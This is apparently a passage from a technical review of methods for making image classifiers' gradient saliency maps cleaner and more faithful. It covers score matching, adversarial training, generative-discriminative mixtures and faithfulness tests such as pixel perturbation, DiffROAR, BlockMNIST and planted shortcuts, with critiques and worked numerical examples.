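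To measure robustness, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each photograph to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. They used it to estimate which directions lead from a photograph to other plausible photographs. They then added noise of a fixed size, either along these directions or at right angles to them, and recorded how much the classifier's outputs changed.

With all three objectives, networks trained with little or no regularization reacted more to noise off the manifold than to noise along it. As regularization increased, the reaction to off-manifold noise fell steadily, while the reaction to noise along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Past a certain strength, the reaction to noise along the manifold also began to fall, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

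Srinivas and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy, since a penalty on the gradient's length treats all directions alike. Reducing the gradient along the manifold makes the training photographs harder to classify, so the two terms of the loss conflict there. There are no photographs off the manifold, so the penalty can shrink the gradient in those directions without raising the cross-entropy.

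A linear model shows the effect in numbers. If one fits it by least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights, the penalty multiplies the weight along each principal direction of the data by $v/(v+\lambda)$, where $v$ is the variance of the data in that direction. Take one direction with variance 1 and another with variance 0.01, which is almost off the manifold:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight kept where variance is 1 | Weight kept where variance is 0.01 |
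|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.1% |

The middle setting removes most of the weight in the second direction and little in the first. The strongest setting removes most of the weight in both, which would ruin the predictions. The example does not explain why the real networks' gradients in the sweep resembled the score less when the pressure was too strong, because its own gradient keeps turning towards the high-variance direction as $\lambda$ grows.

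### Comparing a gradient with a denoiser's output

To quantify how the gradients look, Srinivas and colleagues compared them with a score estimated by a diffusion model. They computed this score from the model's denoised image $D(x,\sigma)$ using the Tweedie-Miyasawa formula, $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$. They set $\sigma$ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels.

They then used LPIPS to measure how similar this picture is to the classifier's gradient. LPIPS here compares the two images' activations in AlexNet, an older image classifier. It matches human judgements of similarity better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison, because a small shift changes most of a picture's pixels but few of the features AlexNet detects. A lower LPIPS means more similar pictures, so the plots show 1 minus LPIPS.

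The noise level affects what the gradients are compared with. For Gaussian data, the true score at a typical image has size $1/\sqrt v$ in a direction with variance $v$. The formula above, evaluated at the same clean image, gives $\sqrt v/(v+\sigma^2)$ instead:

| Standard deviation of the data in this direction | Score of clean data | Estimate at $\sigma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.2 |

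The true score is ten times as large in the direction where the data vary less, while the estimate is one fifth as large there. In photographs, the directions with little variance are mostly fine detail and pixel noise, so the estimate should look much smoother than the true score. A penalty on the gradient also suppresses these directions first, as in the linear model. Part of the measured resemblance may therefore come from the estimate and the penalized gradient being smooth in similar ways.

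Srinivas and colleagues chose both noise levels to make the estimated score look as good as possible. They did this before running the LPIPS comparison, so they did not tune the levels to their results, but they still compared gradients with an estimate chosen for its appearance.

### Three regimes

On CIFAR-10, the resemblance to the score rose gradually with the strength of each of the three objectives, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. Srinivas and colleagues divide the networks into three regimes:

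| Regime | Reaction to off-manifold noise | Reaction to noise along the manifold | Accuracy | Resemblance to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | High | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Falls |

Adversarially trained networks on the reduced ImageNet photographs showed the same rise and fall. For full-size ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues used robust networks that other researchers had trained. The resemblance increased with robustness, but none of these networks was robust enough to show a decline. The diffusion model for this comparison worked at 64 by 64 pixels, so they shrank each photograph before estimating its score.

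The peak is good evidence that more pressure helps only up to a point. With ten seeds and three objectives, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. In practice, it makes sense to stop increasing the pressure once accuracy starts to fall quickly, since the maps are probably getting worse by then too.

The name "Bayes-aligned" is less well supported because, as Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge, the score is only a proxy for the Bayes-optimal gradient. In the two-Gaussian example, the perfect density model matched the class-conditional score exactly but not the class-probability gradients, so alignment with each may peak at different strengths of the training pressure.

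Srinivas and colleagues could have built a closer stand-in from the two CIFAR-10 diffusion models they used, one that takes a class label and one that does not. Subtracting the second model's score from the first's would have estimated the Bayes-optimal class-probability gradient on noisy data, as Ganz and colleagues did for their training targets. The estimate might have been too noisy to use, because the difference would be small for most photographs and the errors of two separately trained models would not cancel. Still, it would have left out the background that all classes share.

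For the main CIFAR-10 measurement, Srinivas and colleagues added up the logit gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with the marginal score. This measurement has a further weakness, because adding a function $g$ to every logit changes the sum by $10\nabla g$ without affecting the probabilities. At the point (0.5, 2) in the two-Gaussian example, the logit gradients of the perfect density model add up to (−1, −4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the marginal score. The network with logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$ also classifies every point the same way as that model, but its logit gradients add up to zero.

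Srinivas and colleagues found qualitatively similar results when they instead compared a single class's logit gradient with the class-conditional score. This makes the peak more credible, but a single logit's gradient also includes a component shared by all the logits. The sweep therefore does not show how the log-odds gradient changes with the training pressure, although it would be easy to compute for the same networks.

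One of their experiments does not use the score. They made images containing a handwritten digit and the letter A, which was placed at random above or below the digit. The letter is the same in every image, so it carries no information about the digit. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and measured how much the classifier's output changed. An ordinary ResNet-18 reacted less to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore changed how the classifier behaves as well as how its gradients look, though the experiment shows this only for a distractor that is easy to ignore.

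### What explicit score matching would add

None of these objectives trains a density model. If their gradients still come to resemble the score, clean maps do not require an explicit density objective. The CIFAR-100 experiment also suggests this, since gradient-norm regularization did better on the GAN-test than score matching.

The mathematics shows one difference between the two approaches. For small noise of variance $\sigma^2$, training on noisy photographs with label $i$ adds approximately the following term to the cross-entropy:

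$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big[\sum_j p_j\,\big\lVert\nabla f_j-\textstyle\sum_k p_k\nabla f_k\big\rVert^2+\sum_j p_j\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 f_j-\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 f_i\Big]$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. The first sum measures how much the classes' logit gradients differ from one another. The other two terms compare the curvature of the correct logit with the average curvature of all the logits. A function added equally to every logit cancels throughout. Adversarial training also leaves such a function free, because its loss depends only on the probabilities.

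The term $\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 f_i$ has a positive sign in the score-matching objective and a negative sign in the noise objective. Score matching rewards a dog logit that falls when noise is added to a photo of a dog, whereas training on noise rewards a dog logit that stays high relative to the other logits. A network can do both if noise lowers all its logits but the dog logit stays the highest.

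Unlike noise and adversarial training, the explicit penalty controls the part that all the logits share. That part is useful for generating images or recognising unusual inputs, but it has no effect on the probabilities.

Explicit score matching might still improve the features from which the network computes its class probabilities. Testing this would require comparing both kinds of penalty at equal accuracy, which neither published sweep allows. The 2021 experiment tested 20 settings of score matching but only one of the gradient-norm penalty. The 2023 sweep tested many settings of that penalty but included no score-matching network. The first used the GAN-test and the second used LPIPS, so their results cannot be combined in one graph.

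### From pure classification to pure generation

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did vary an explicit density objective. They trained joint energy-based models with eleven mixtures of classification and generation, to find out which mixture behaves most like human vision. They kept the architecture and the data fixed and maximised

$$\alpha\,c\,\mathcal L_G+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_D$$

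Here $\mathcal L_D$ is the log-probability of the correct labels and $\mathcal L_G$ is the log-density of the images. At $\alpha=0$ the network is trained only to classify, and at $\alpha=1$ only to model images. The factor $c$ rescales the generative term so that the two terms have gradients of similar size with respect to the weights. Without it, the gradients can differ by orders of magnitude, and $\alpha=0.5$ would not balance the two terms equally. At $\alpha=0.3$, the generative term's gradient is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, of the size of the classification term's.

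Only one of the six comparisons with people concerns saliency maps. It uses ClickMe, a dataset in which participants marked the parts of ImageNet photographs that they found informative for recognising the object. Chang Ortega and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each network's attribution map and the human map, then divided it by the agreement among participants. A value of 1 means that a network agrees with people as much as people agree with each other.

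The correlation was highest at $\alpha=0.3$ and lower at both ends. In the example maps, the purely discriminative network's attributions are diffuse and fragmented. At $\alpha=0.3$, the attributions concentrate on parts of the object that people also marked, and at higher values they lose this focus.

The curve averages only two random seeds per setting, which is not many for locating a maximum among eleven points. Even if $\alpha$ had no effect, the highest of eleven noisy values would fall between the two ends 9 times out of 11. A maximum in the middle is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the gradual rise and fall is more convincing. It is also easy to do better than $\alpha=1$, because at that setting the network is not trained to classify.

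The best mixture was different for other tests. It was about 0.8 for matching the distribution of people's answers on ambiguous images, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the rest. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that more discriminative networks do better on ClickMe because people mark the features that separate categories, though they describe this explanation as post hoc.

Their text does not give the accuracy of each ImageNet network, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy, if any, the network loses in exchange for the better match at $\alpha=0.3$. They allowed up to four days each on one graphics card for most of the ImageNet networks and up to five days each for the four most generative ones, so one full sweep could take 48 days of computing time.

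### Maps drawn through a decoder

To reduce the computation needed for generative training, Chang Ortega and colleagues trained the ImageNet networks not on pixels but on latent codes, which are photographs compressed by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. This apparently did not harm classification, since a discriminative network trained on pixels reached nearly the same accuracy as the latent-code network at $\alpha=0$.

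It does complicate the saliency maps. The usual procedure would carry the gradient back through the encoder, the half of the autoencoder that compresses the image. Chang Ortega and colleagues feared that the encoder would dominate the result. They multiplied the gradient with respect to the latent code $z$ by the derivatives of the decoder, the half that turns codes into images:

$$\phi=J_{\text{dec}}\,\nabla_z \log p_\theta(z)$$

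The result shows how the decoded image would change if the latent code moved a small step along the gradient. A pixel gradient shows how the output would change if the image changed.

The gradient with respect to the pixels can differ from the map drawn through the decoder. Suppose an image has two pixels that are always equal in the training data. The encoder uses only the first, the decoder copies its value to both, and the logit equals the latent code. The gradient is then (1, 0), but the map drawn through the decoder is (1, 1), which highlights a pixel that has no effect on the logit. A real encoder is unlikely to discard half of the image, but the two maps are still not guaranteed to agree on photographs.

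The interpretation also depends on which output the map explains. The derivation in the appendix differentiates what Chang Ortega and colleagues call the energy density, and does not specify a class logit. If the energy density is the density of the image regardless of class, the map would be the same for every label. Classification alone does not train that density, so the network at $\alpha=0$ would then have had poor maps even if it relied on the same features as people do.

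The decoder probably also makes every map look more natural, because it turns almost any small change in the code into a plausible change in the picture. But all eleven settings use the same decoder, so the differences between their maps must come from the classifiers.

Joint training also makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input, as Jiang and colleagues showed by measuring energy under attack. The network's smoothness can therefore vary even when the architecture is held constant. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Wolff and colleagues, who partly reproduced the human-like behaviour of generative models by blurring the inputs to an ordinary classifier. A second sweep that varied only a smoothness penalty, with the same networks and the same test, would show whether the density objective causes the peak at 0.3.

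### Sparse maps without a density model

Adversarial training can also shape saliency maps, without a sampler, a trace estimate or a diffusion model. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) showed how the limit on the attack determines which gradients the training encourages.

Suppose an attack may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss. To first order, the change $\delta$ raises the loss by $g^\top\delta$. The worst attack changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, and raises the loss by

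$$\epsilon\sum_k|g_k|=\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$$

Training on attacked images is therefore approximately the same as adding this term to the ordinary loss. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a Euclidean length of about 1, so gradient-norm regularization penalizes them about equally. But their absolute entries add up to 1 and 1.42, so the new term gives the gradient containing a zero a smaller penalty. This produces sparse maps, in which most pixels are dark.

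Other limits on the attack lead to other structures. Gong and colleagues derived a limit whose penalty groups pixels into patches, so whole patches become bright or dark together. Another limit gives the elastic net penalty, which adds the squared length of the gradient to the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The method needs only one attack step per batch, which keeps computation low.

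They trained EfficientNet classifiers on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and computed the maps from the softmax outputs. Adding the same function to every logit leaves these outputs unchanged, so it cannot explain the changes in the maps. The Gini index in the table measures sparsity and is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the brightness. For DiffROAR, they removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels from the images and trained new networks on what remained. A positive score means removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered accuracy more.

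| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.53% | 1.81% | 89.04% |
| Sum of absolute entries, $\epsilon=0.01$ | 56.73% | 2.95% | 90.46% |
| Sum of absolute entries, $\epsilon=0.05$ | 62.04% | 2.12% | 84.13% |
| Sum of absolute entries, $\epsilon=0.10$ | 65.53% | 1.97% | 78.85% |
| Patches, $\epsilon=0.10$ | 50.07% | 2.57% | 86.83% |
| Patches, $\epsilon=1.00$ | 52.70% | 0.40% | 83.80% |
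| Elastic net, $\epsilon_1=0.01$, $\epsilon_2=0.05$ | 57.35% | 3.24% | 87.67% |

The three rows for the sum of absolute entries form a small sweep over $\epsilon$. Sparsity increases with $\epsilon$, but DiffROAR is best at the weakest setting and then falls almost to the level of standard training, so the sparsest map is not the most informative. Accuracy also drops by more than 11 points. DiffROAR scores are small throughout, and the table has no error bars, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain. The score also depends on what new networks can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original classifier relied on.

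Gong and colleagues also claim that their maps gain sparsity without losing fidelity. They compare these maps with those from methods that clean up a finished map, for example by setting its small entries to zero. In a pixel perturbation test with 100 steps, zeroing small entries scored 36% lower than the unmodified gradient, and a more elaborate method, Sparse MoreauGrad, scored 46% lower than the smoothed gradient it builds on. The maps from adversarial training lose no fidelity by this measure, because they are the unmodified gradients of the new network. But the comparison uses the gradient as its reference, so it cannot show whether the gradient itself is faithful.

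One of Gong and colleagues' findings conflicts with the 2023 sweep. When they put the gradient penalty directly into the loss, without an attack, the maps stayed unstructured, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. Srinivas and colleagues did get score-like gradients from a direct penalty, but they lowered the learning rate in proportion when the penalty was strong. That may explain part of the difference, though the networks and image sizes also differed.

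Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied very weak pressure mathematically. They proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, a method closely related to adversarial training converges to a classifier with the lowest possible loss as the data and the network grow and $\epsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate. If several classifiers share that loss, the method converges to the one with the smallest combination of average gradient size and network complexity. When the attack limits the change to each pixel, the gradient size is again the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

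This suggests that a little pressure could give sparse maps without reducing accuracy, as in the first setting of Gong and colleagues. But the selection matters only if several classifiers tie for the lowest cross-entropy. The theorem assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input space, which rules out ties because the cross-entropy is strictly convex. Photographs occupy only a small part of that space, so ties are plausible in practice, but the proof does not cover that case.

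Stronger pressure can also make the maps less stable. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary networks with networks adversarially trained at one strength per dataset. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index from 0.49 to 0.68 and lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5%. Adding noise to the image changed the maps less, but changed them more relative to the change in the logits (from 2.33 to 2.55 on a measure where lower is better). On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, while the Gini index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. Gong and colleagues gained far more sparsity on the same dataset with no loss of accuracy, so the accuracy lost in making maps sparse evidently depends a great deal on how the network is trained.

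### The best strength depends on the measure

| Study | What varied | Measure | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | Strength of three robustness objectives | Resemblance to the score | Intermediate |
| Chang Ortega and colleagues | Share of generative training | Match with regions people marked | $\alpha=0.3$ |
| Gong and colleagues | Penalty on absolute gradient entries | Sparsity | Strongest tested |
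| Gong and colleagues | Penalty on absolute gradient entries | DiffROAR | Weakest tested |

The two larger sweeps both had their best results at intermediate strengths, but these optima may not be equivalent, because one sweep measured resemblance to a generative model's output and the other measured agreement with people. The strength of adversarial training also can't be converted to a value of $\alpha$.

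A second experiment by Gong and colleagues suggests that these measures can diverge. They trained a classifier to distinguish 200 kinds of birds and compared its saliency maps with records of where bird experts had looked. The table gives the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each map. One version of the training penalized the gradient's Euclidean length. The other weighted this penalty by the experts' gaze, so that it mainly suppressed the gradient where they had not looked.

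| Penalty strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, ordinary penalty | 33.42% | 32.92% | 33.52% | 34.22% | 31.83% |
| Overlap, gaze-weighted penalty | 33.42% | 35.07% | 38.74% | 42.63% | 50.62% |
| Accuracy, gaze-weighted penalty | 67.58% | 67.50% | 66.56% | 66.65% | 64.99% |

The ordinary penalty hardly changed the overlap at any strength, but in the ClickMe test, adding some generative training brought the maps closer to what people marked. A density objective may therefore contribute something that smoothness alone does not, though the two experiments used different photographs, networks and records of human attention.

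The gaze-weighted penalty raised the overlap by 17 points and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. As with gradients copied from a diffusion model, the loss trained the network to produce the maps that the test scores highly. The ordinary penalty barely changed the overlap, which Gong and colleagues explain by noting that networks may use different helpful features than people do. If so, a map with low overlap can still accurately show what the classifier uses.

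An engineer who set the penalty's strength by agreement with ClickMe or resemblance to the score would also favour the setting whose map shows the dog, even if the classifier still relied on the lawn to recognise dogs.

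## Tests of whether the improved gradients are faithful

A logit's gradient always describes accurately how tiny pixel changes affect that logit, so no training method can make it more faithful in this narrow sense. But an engineer also needs a saliency map to predict the effect of visible changes, such as painting over a dog, and to separate the features the network relies on from those it doesn't.

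Srinivas and Fleuret used pixel perturbation to test two claims that researchers have made about penalised networks. The first is that a penalised network's gradients describe that network better than an ordinary network's gradients describe the ordinary network. The second is that a penalised network's gradients also help to explain an ordinary network, which has different weights.

### Blanking out the least relevant pixels

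The researchers tested their four CIFAR-100 networks, one trained with no penalty and the others with score matching, anti-score matching or gradient-norm regularization. For each photograph, they ranked the pixels by the logit gradient, replaced the lowest-ranked ones with the photograph's mean pixel value, and recorded the network's accuracy. If the gradient ranks pixels well, replacing the lowest-ranked ones should reduce accuracy only slightly.

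In the first experiment, each network classified photographs altered according to its own gradients. The score-matching and gradient-norm networks did best and the anti-score-matching network did worst on both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10.

Until then, researchers had used this test only to compare maps of a single network. When it is used to compare different networks, the score depends on both how well the map ranks the pixels and how robust the network is to blanked pixels. Suppose that blanking a fifth of the pixels at random leaves an ordinary network with 40% accuracy and a penalised one with 60%, and that choosing the pixels by gradient raises these figures to 50% and 63%. The penalised network still scores higher, but its map improves on a random choice by only 3 points, compared with 10 for the ordinary network. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two effects.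 Plotting each network's accuracy under a random ranking would help to separate them.

The test is also a weak check on the top of the ranking. A map could correctly rank the sky lowest but place the dog above the grass, even though the network relies on the grass. The test would reveal this mistake only once the grass was blanked.

### Explaining one network with another's gradients

In the second experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret removed the difference in robustness by having a single standard network classify all the altered photographs. They used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to alter. The gradients from the score-matching and gradient-norm networks did better than the standard network's own gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that score matching makes gradients more explanatory.

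A penalised network's gradient could well predict the standard network's response to large changes better than the standard network's own gradient does, even though it comes from different weights. All four networks learned from the same photographs and probably rely on similar regions. The standard network's gradient may show those regions only through a lot of noise, because it measures the effect of tiny changes, while the test makes large ones.

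But the penalised gradients may only be locating the object. Blanking the background does little harm to any network that relies on the object, so an outline drawn by someone who had never seen the network might do well too. The test can distinguish this explanation from faithfulness only when the standard network relies on something other than the object. If a network recognised dogs by the lawn, using a map that outlines the dog would mean blanking the lawn first, and accuracy would collapse. The CIFAR experiments did not include a network with a known fault of this kind.

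The choice of replacement may also favour some maps. If a photograph's mean brightness is 120 and its sky is an even 125, replacing the sky with the mean changes each pixel by only 5 levels. A ranking based on distance from the mean could therefore score well without using a network. A grainy map also scatters its lowest-ranked pixels, so blanking them covers the object in speckle, whereas a smooth map tends to group them in the background. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) criticises pixel-removal scores in general because they depend on the replacement value and the order of removal.

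The same paper measures an "explanation gap", the discrepancy between explanations of a surrogate model and those of the original. The measure was designed for methods that explain a network after training, but a penalised network that stands in for a standard one is also a surrogate. The 2021 experiment shows that this surrogate's maps scored better on average, but not whether they would reveal a fault that only the original network has.

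### Why the test should not use logits

Some earlier researchers measured the effect of blanking pixels by how much a logit changed. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that this change is the logarithm of the density ratio from their check on noisy photographs, except that pixels are blanked instead of made noisy. The test therefore measures how typical the altered image is under the implicit density model. Suppose blanking some pixels lowers the dog photograph's logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 1, −1 and −2. The dog logit falls by 2 and the implicit density falls by a factor of 7.4, but the dog probability stays at 84%.

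This matters especially for a score-matched network, because its penalty directly trains the logit to fall when noise is added. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording probabilities or accuracy, and they used accuracy in both experiments. Adding the same function to every logit doesn't change accuracy, but accuracy is a coarse measure. If the probability of "dog" falls from 84% to 51%, the predicted class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The change in log-odds would show this fall, and a function added to every logit would still cancel.

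Srinivas and Fleuret rely on the same distinction when they advise against using logit gradients unless the network was trained with one of the two penalties. They make this exception because, they say, the gradients of these networks estimate the gradient of the data distribution more reliably. They add that such gradients may be useful despite not being directly related to the discriminative model. Their argument for the penalised maps is therefore mainly that the maps describe the data well.

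### Retraining on the highlighted pixels

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced DiffROAR, which Gong and colleagues later used for their sparse maps. The score is the accuracy of a network retrained on only the $k$ percent of pixels with the largest gradients, minus the accuracy of one retrained on only the $k$ percent with the smallest. A random ranking of pixels scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification.

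Standard ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever $k$ was below about 40%. A standard fully connected network did no better than random on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), though it scored above zero on images of house numbers. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and training against stronger attacks raised the scores further. At $k=20\%$, three other network designs scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points with standard training and about 15 with adversarial training.

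Shah and colleagues found the same pattern for gradients of the loss on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A function common to all the logits cannot explain the advantage of adversarial training in these loss gradients, so their result is stronger evidence about classification than a comparison of logit maps alone.

The network is retrained because an image with most of its pixels missing looks unlike anything the original network learned from. Without retraining, the ResNets gave a similar result, but both the standard and adversarially trained fully connected networks scored above zero.

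The drawback of retraining, as with the sparse maps, is that the new network may not rely on the same pixels as the old one. If the old network recognises dogs by the lawn, a map outlining the dog could still get a high score, because a new network can learn from the dogs themselves. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. They also note that the test fails for highly redundant data. If every pixel is positive in one class and negative in the other, any single pixel is enough to determine the label, so no ranking of the pixels can score higher than another.

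### Images in which the signal is known

To avoid that assumption, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the whole pattern block to zero left almost all their predictions unchanged. This check shows which block the networks use without relying on a saliency map.

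The gradients of the standard networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to "feature leakage", in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too.

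They then proved a version of this for simpler data. In the smallest case, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other nine are zero. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large at the first five positions and zero at the last five.

A made-up function with this property is $f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$, where a positive output means label +1. If the signal is at the second position, the output is 1 and comes entirely from $x_2$. But the gradient is 1 at all five positions, which is correct because changing $x_4$ from 0 to −2 would flip the label. The gradient shows where a signal *would* matter, but it would mislead a user who wants to know what produced this output. Shah and colleagues make the same point about the pattern block.

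Shah and colleagues also trained networks to withstand attacks that change each number by up to 0.35. The sum above fails under such an attack, because lowering the first five numbers by 0.35 each turns the output from 1 to −0.75. A function that disregards small values does better:

$$\tilde f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{5}h(x_j),\qquad h(t)=\operatorname{sign}(t)\,\max(|t|-0.35,\,0)$$

At the same input its output is 0.65, and the attack can lower it only to 0.30, so the classification stays correct. Its gradient is 1 at the second position and 0 everywhere else. Both functions classify all the data correctly, but they respond differently to changes that never occur in the data. The trained networks had the same two gradient patterns. Here adversarial training changed the classifier itself, and the cleaner map accurately describes the changed classifier.

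A score-matching penalty might not have the same effect. The pattern block looks the same in every BlockMNIST image, so altering it makes an image less typical of both classes, and a good density model should assign the altered image a lower density. The model's logit gradient would vanish on the pattern only where the pattern is exactly at the peak of the learned density. The class-probability gradient could vanish on the pattern even away from that peak, as it does for the uninformative coordinate in the two-Gaussian example. BlockMNIST would therefore be a simple way to compare the two gradients of a score-matched network.

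Srinivas and colleagues adapted the design in 2023 by replacing the pattern with the letter A. Adversarial training made a network react much less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. They measured this reaction but showed the gradients only as pictures. Measuring the reaction to small noise is almost the same as measuring the gradients, so a separate test of the gradient map would need larger changes, such as deleting the letter or replacing it with another letter.

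Gong and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks on artificial images in which one region marks an object's location and another contains the feature that distinguishes the classes. The table compares the maps with the distinguishing region and counts everything else as background. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Recall | Precision | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.47 | 16.22 | 10.22 |
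| Sum of absolute entries | 65.06 | 30.84 | 4.70 |
| Patches | 63.78 | 29.77 | 4.99 |
| Elastic net | 65.65 | 31.29 | 4.66 |

The three adversarial methods nearly doubled the precision. But when Gong and colleagues scored the location region separately instead of treating it as background, recall and precision were both lower than with standard training. They attribute the lower scores to the sparser maps, in which the location region was also dimmer.

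The correct answer in this test comes from how the images were made. The standard network's map highlighted the location more clearly than the distinguishing feature. If that network used the location to find the feature, its map was more faithful than it appears in the table. Blanking the location region and recording the network's output, as Shah and colleagues did with their pattern block, would show whether the network used the location.

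### Randomising the weights or the labels

A saliency map cannot explain what a network has learned if it stays the same when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this by randomizing the weights, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and comparing the maps before and after. The gradient of the linear function $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, for example, is $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map.

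According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), plain gradients pass because they change a lot. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values during the backward pass, fails because it works much like an edge detector and keeps drawing the object's outline. The textbook stresses that passing is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

A penalised network's gradients would very probably pass the weight-randomisation test as well, but passing would not show whether they describe the network's classifier or its density model. The two share the same weights, so randomising those weights destroys both, and the gradients would change in either case.

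A more targeted randomization test could separate the class-specific part of a gradient map from the part common to all the logits. In most classifiers, the last layer gives each class a weight vector $w_i$, which equals the average over all classes plus a difference, $w_i=\bar w+d_i$. Replacing only the differences with random vectors that sum to zero scrambles the classification but leaves the average logit unchanged. If the map for "dog" hardly changed, it would mostly reflect the common part.

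Another check is to train a network on randomly shuffled labels. Such a network cannot learn from the labels what distinguishes dogs from cats, so its maps should not highlight the features that distinguish them. With shuffled labels, every class contains the same mixture of photographs, so each class-conditional score equals the marginal score. The score-matching penalty would still train the logit gradients towards that score, which could produce clean maps from a network that classifies new photographs no better than chance.

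Gradient-norm regularization has no term that rewards matching the photographs' density, so its gradients should be much less likely to resemble objects when the labels are shuffled. If the two penalties still produced equally clean maps, smoothness would be the more likely cause of both.

### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task, such as the hospital's tag on a radiograph. If researchers add a shortcut to the training data themselves, they know where a faithful map should be bright.

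Ordinary gradients can find some shortcuts. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) planted a shortcut at the first point of the sequences in one class and trained a ResNet-18 on them. The gradient averaged over that class was concentrated around this point, but was spread fairly evenly when the network was trained on the original data. This is a favourable case, because the shortcut is always in the same place and averaging removes noise. Still, it shows that a gradient map can look noisy and be useful, and that a penalty would make the map less faithful if it reduced the gradient at the shortcut without reducing the network's reliance on it.

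Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied this danger directly, though with other penalties. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then compared ways of training a network to use the garment:

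- penalising the gradient outside the garment
- training the gradient to match the garment's outline
- training on extra images that show only the garment
- discouraging confident answers when the garment is missing

The first two act on the map, and the last two change the images that the network learns from.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured accuracy on test images where they had assigned the shortcut at random, so that it could not help the classifier. The methods that act on the map increased the share of the map's brightness on the garment by up to 14 points on average, but improved this accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on garments alone improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points but had a smaller effect on the maps. So a map can improve a lot while the classifier changes little, or the reverse.

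Tests on two further sets of images, one showing only the garment and the other only the shortcut, confirmed what the networks relied on. With the coloured square as the shortcut, an ordinary ResNet-18 was more accurate on the square alone than on the garment alone, even when the square matched the class in only half of the training images.

A result especially relevant to penalised gradients comes from the case where the square matched the class in 95% of the images. Combining all four methods made the network more accurate on images with random squares, reduced its reliance on the square and moved its maps onto the garment. Yet its maps scored lower for faithfulness on a perturbation test than the ordinary network's maps. Dembinsky and colleagues think that training shifted the maps towards the garment more than it shifted the network's behaviour. The ordinary network's map highlighted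 the square, which accurately reflected how that network classified the images.

Unlike score matching, these penalties use an outline of the garment as the correct answer. Score matching would train the network to model the square along with everything else in the image. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about optimising how a map looks, but it doesn't show what a density objective would do. A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no faithfulness test of a score-matched classifier, with or without a planted shortcut.

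### The missing experiment

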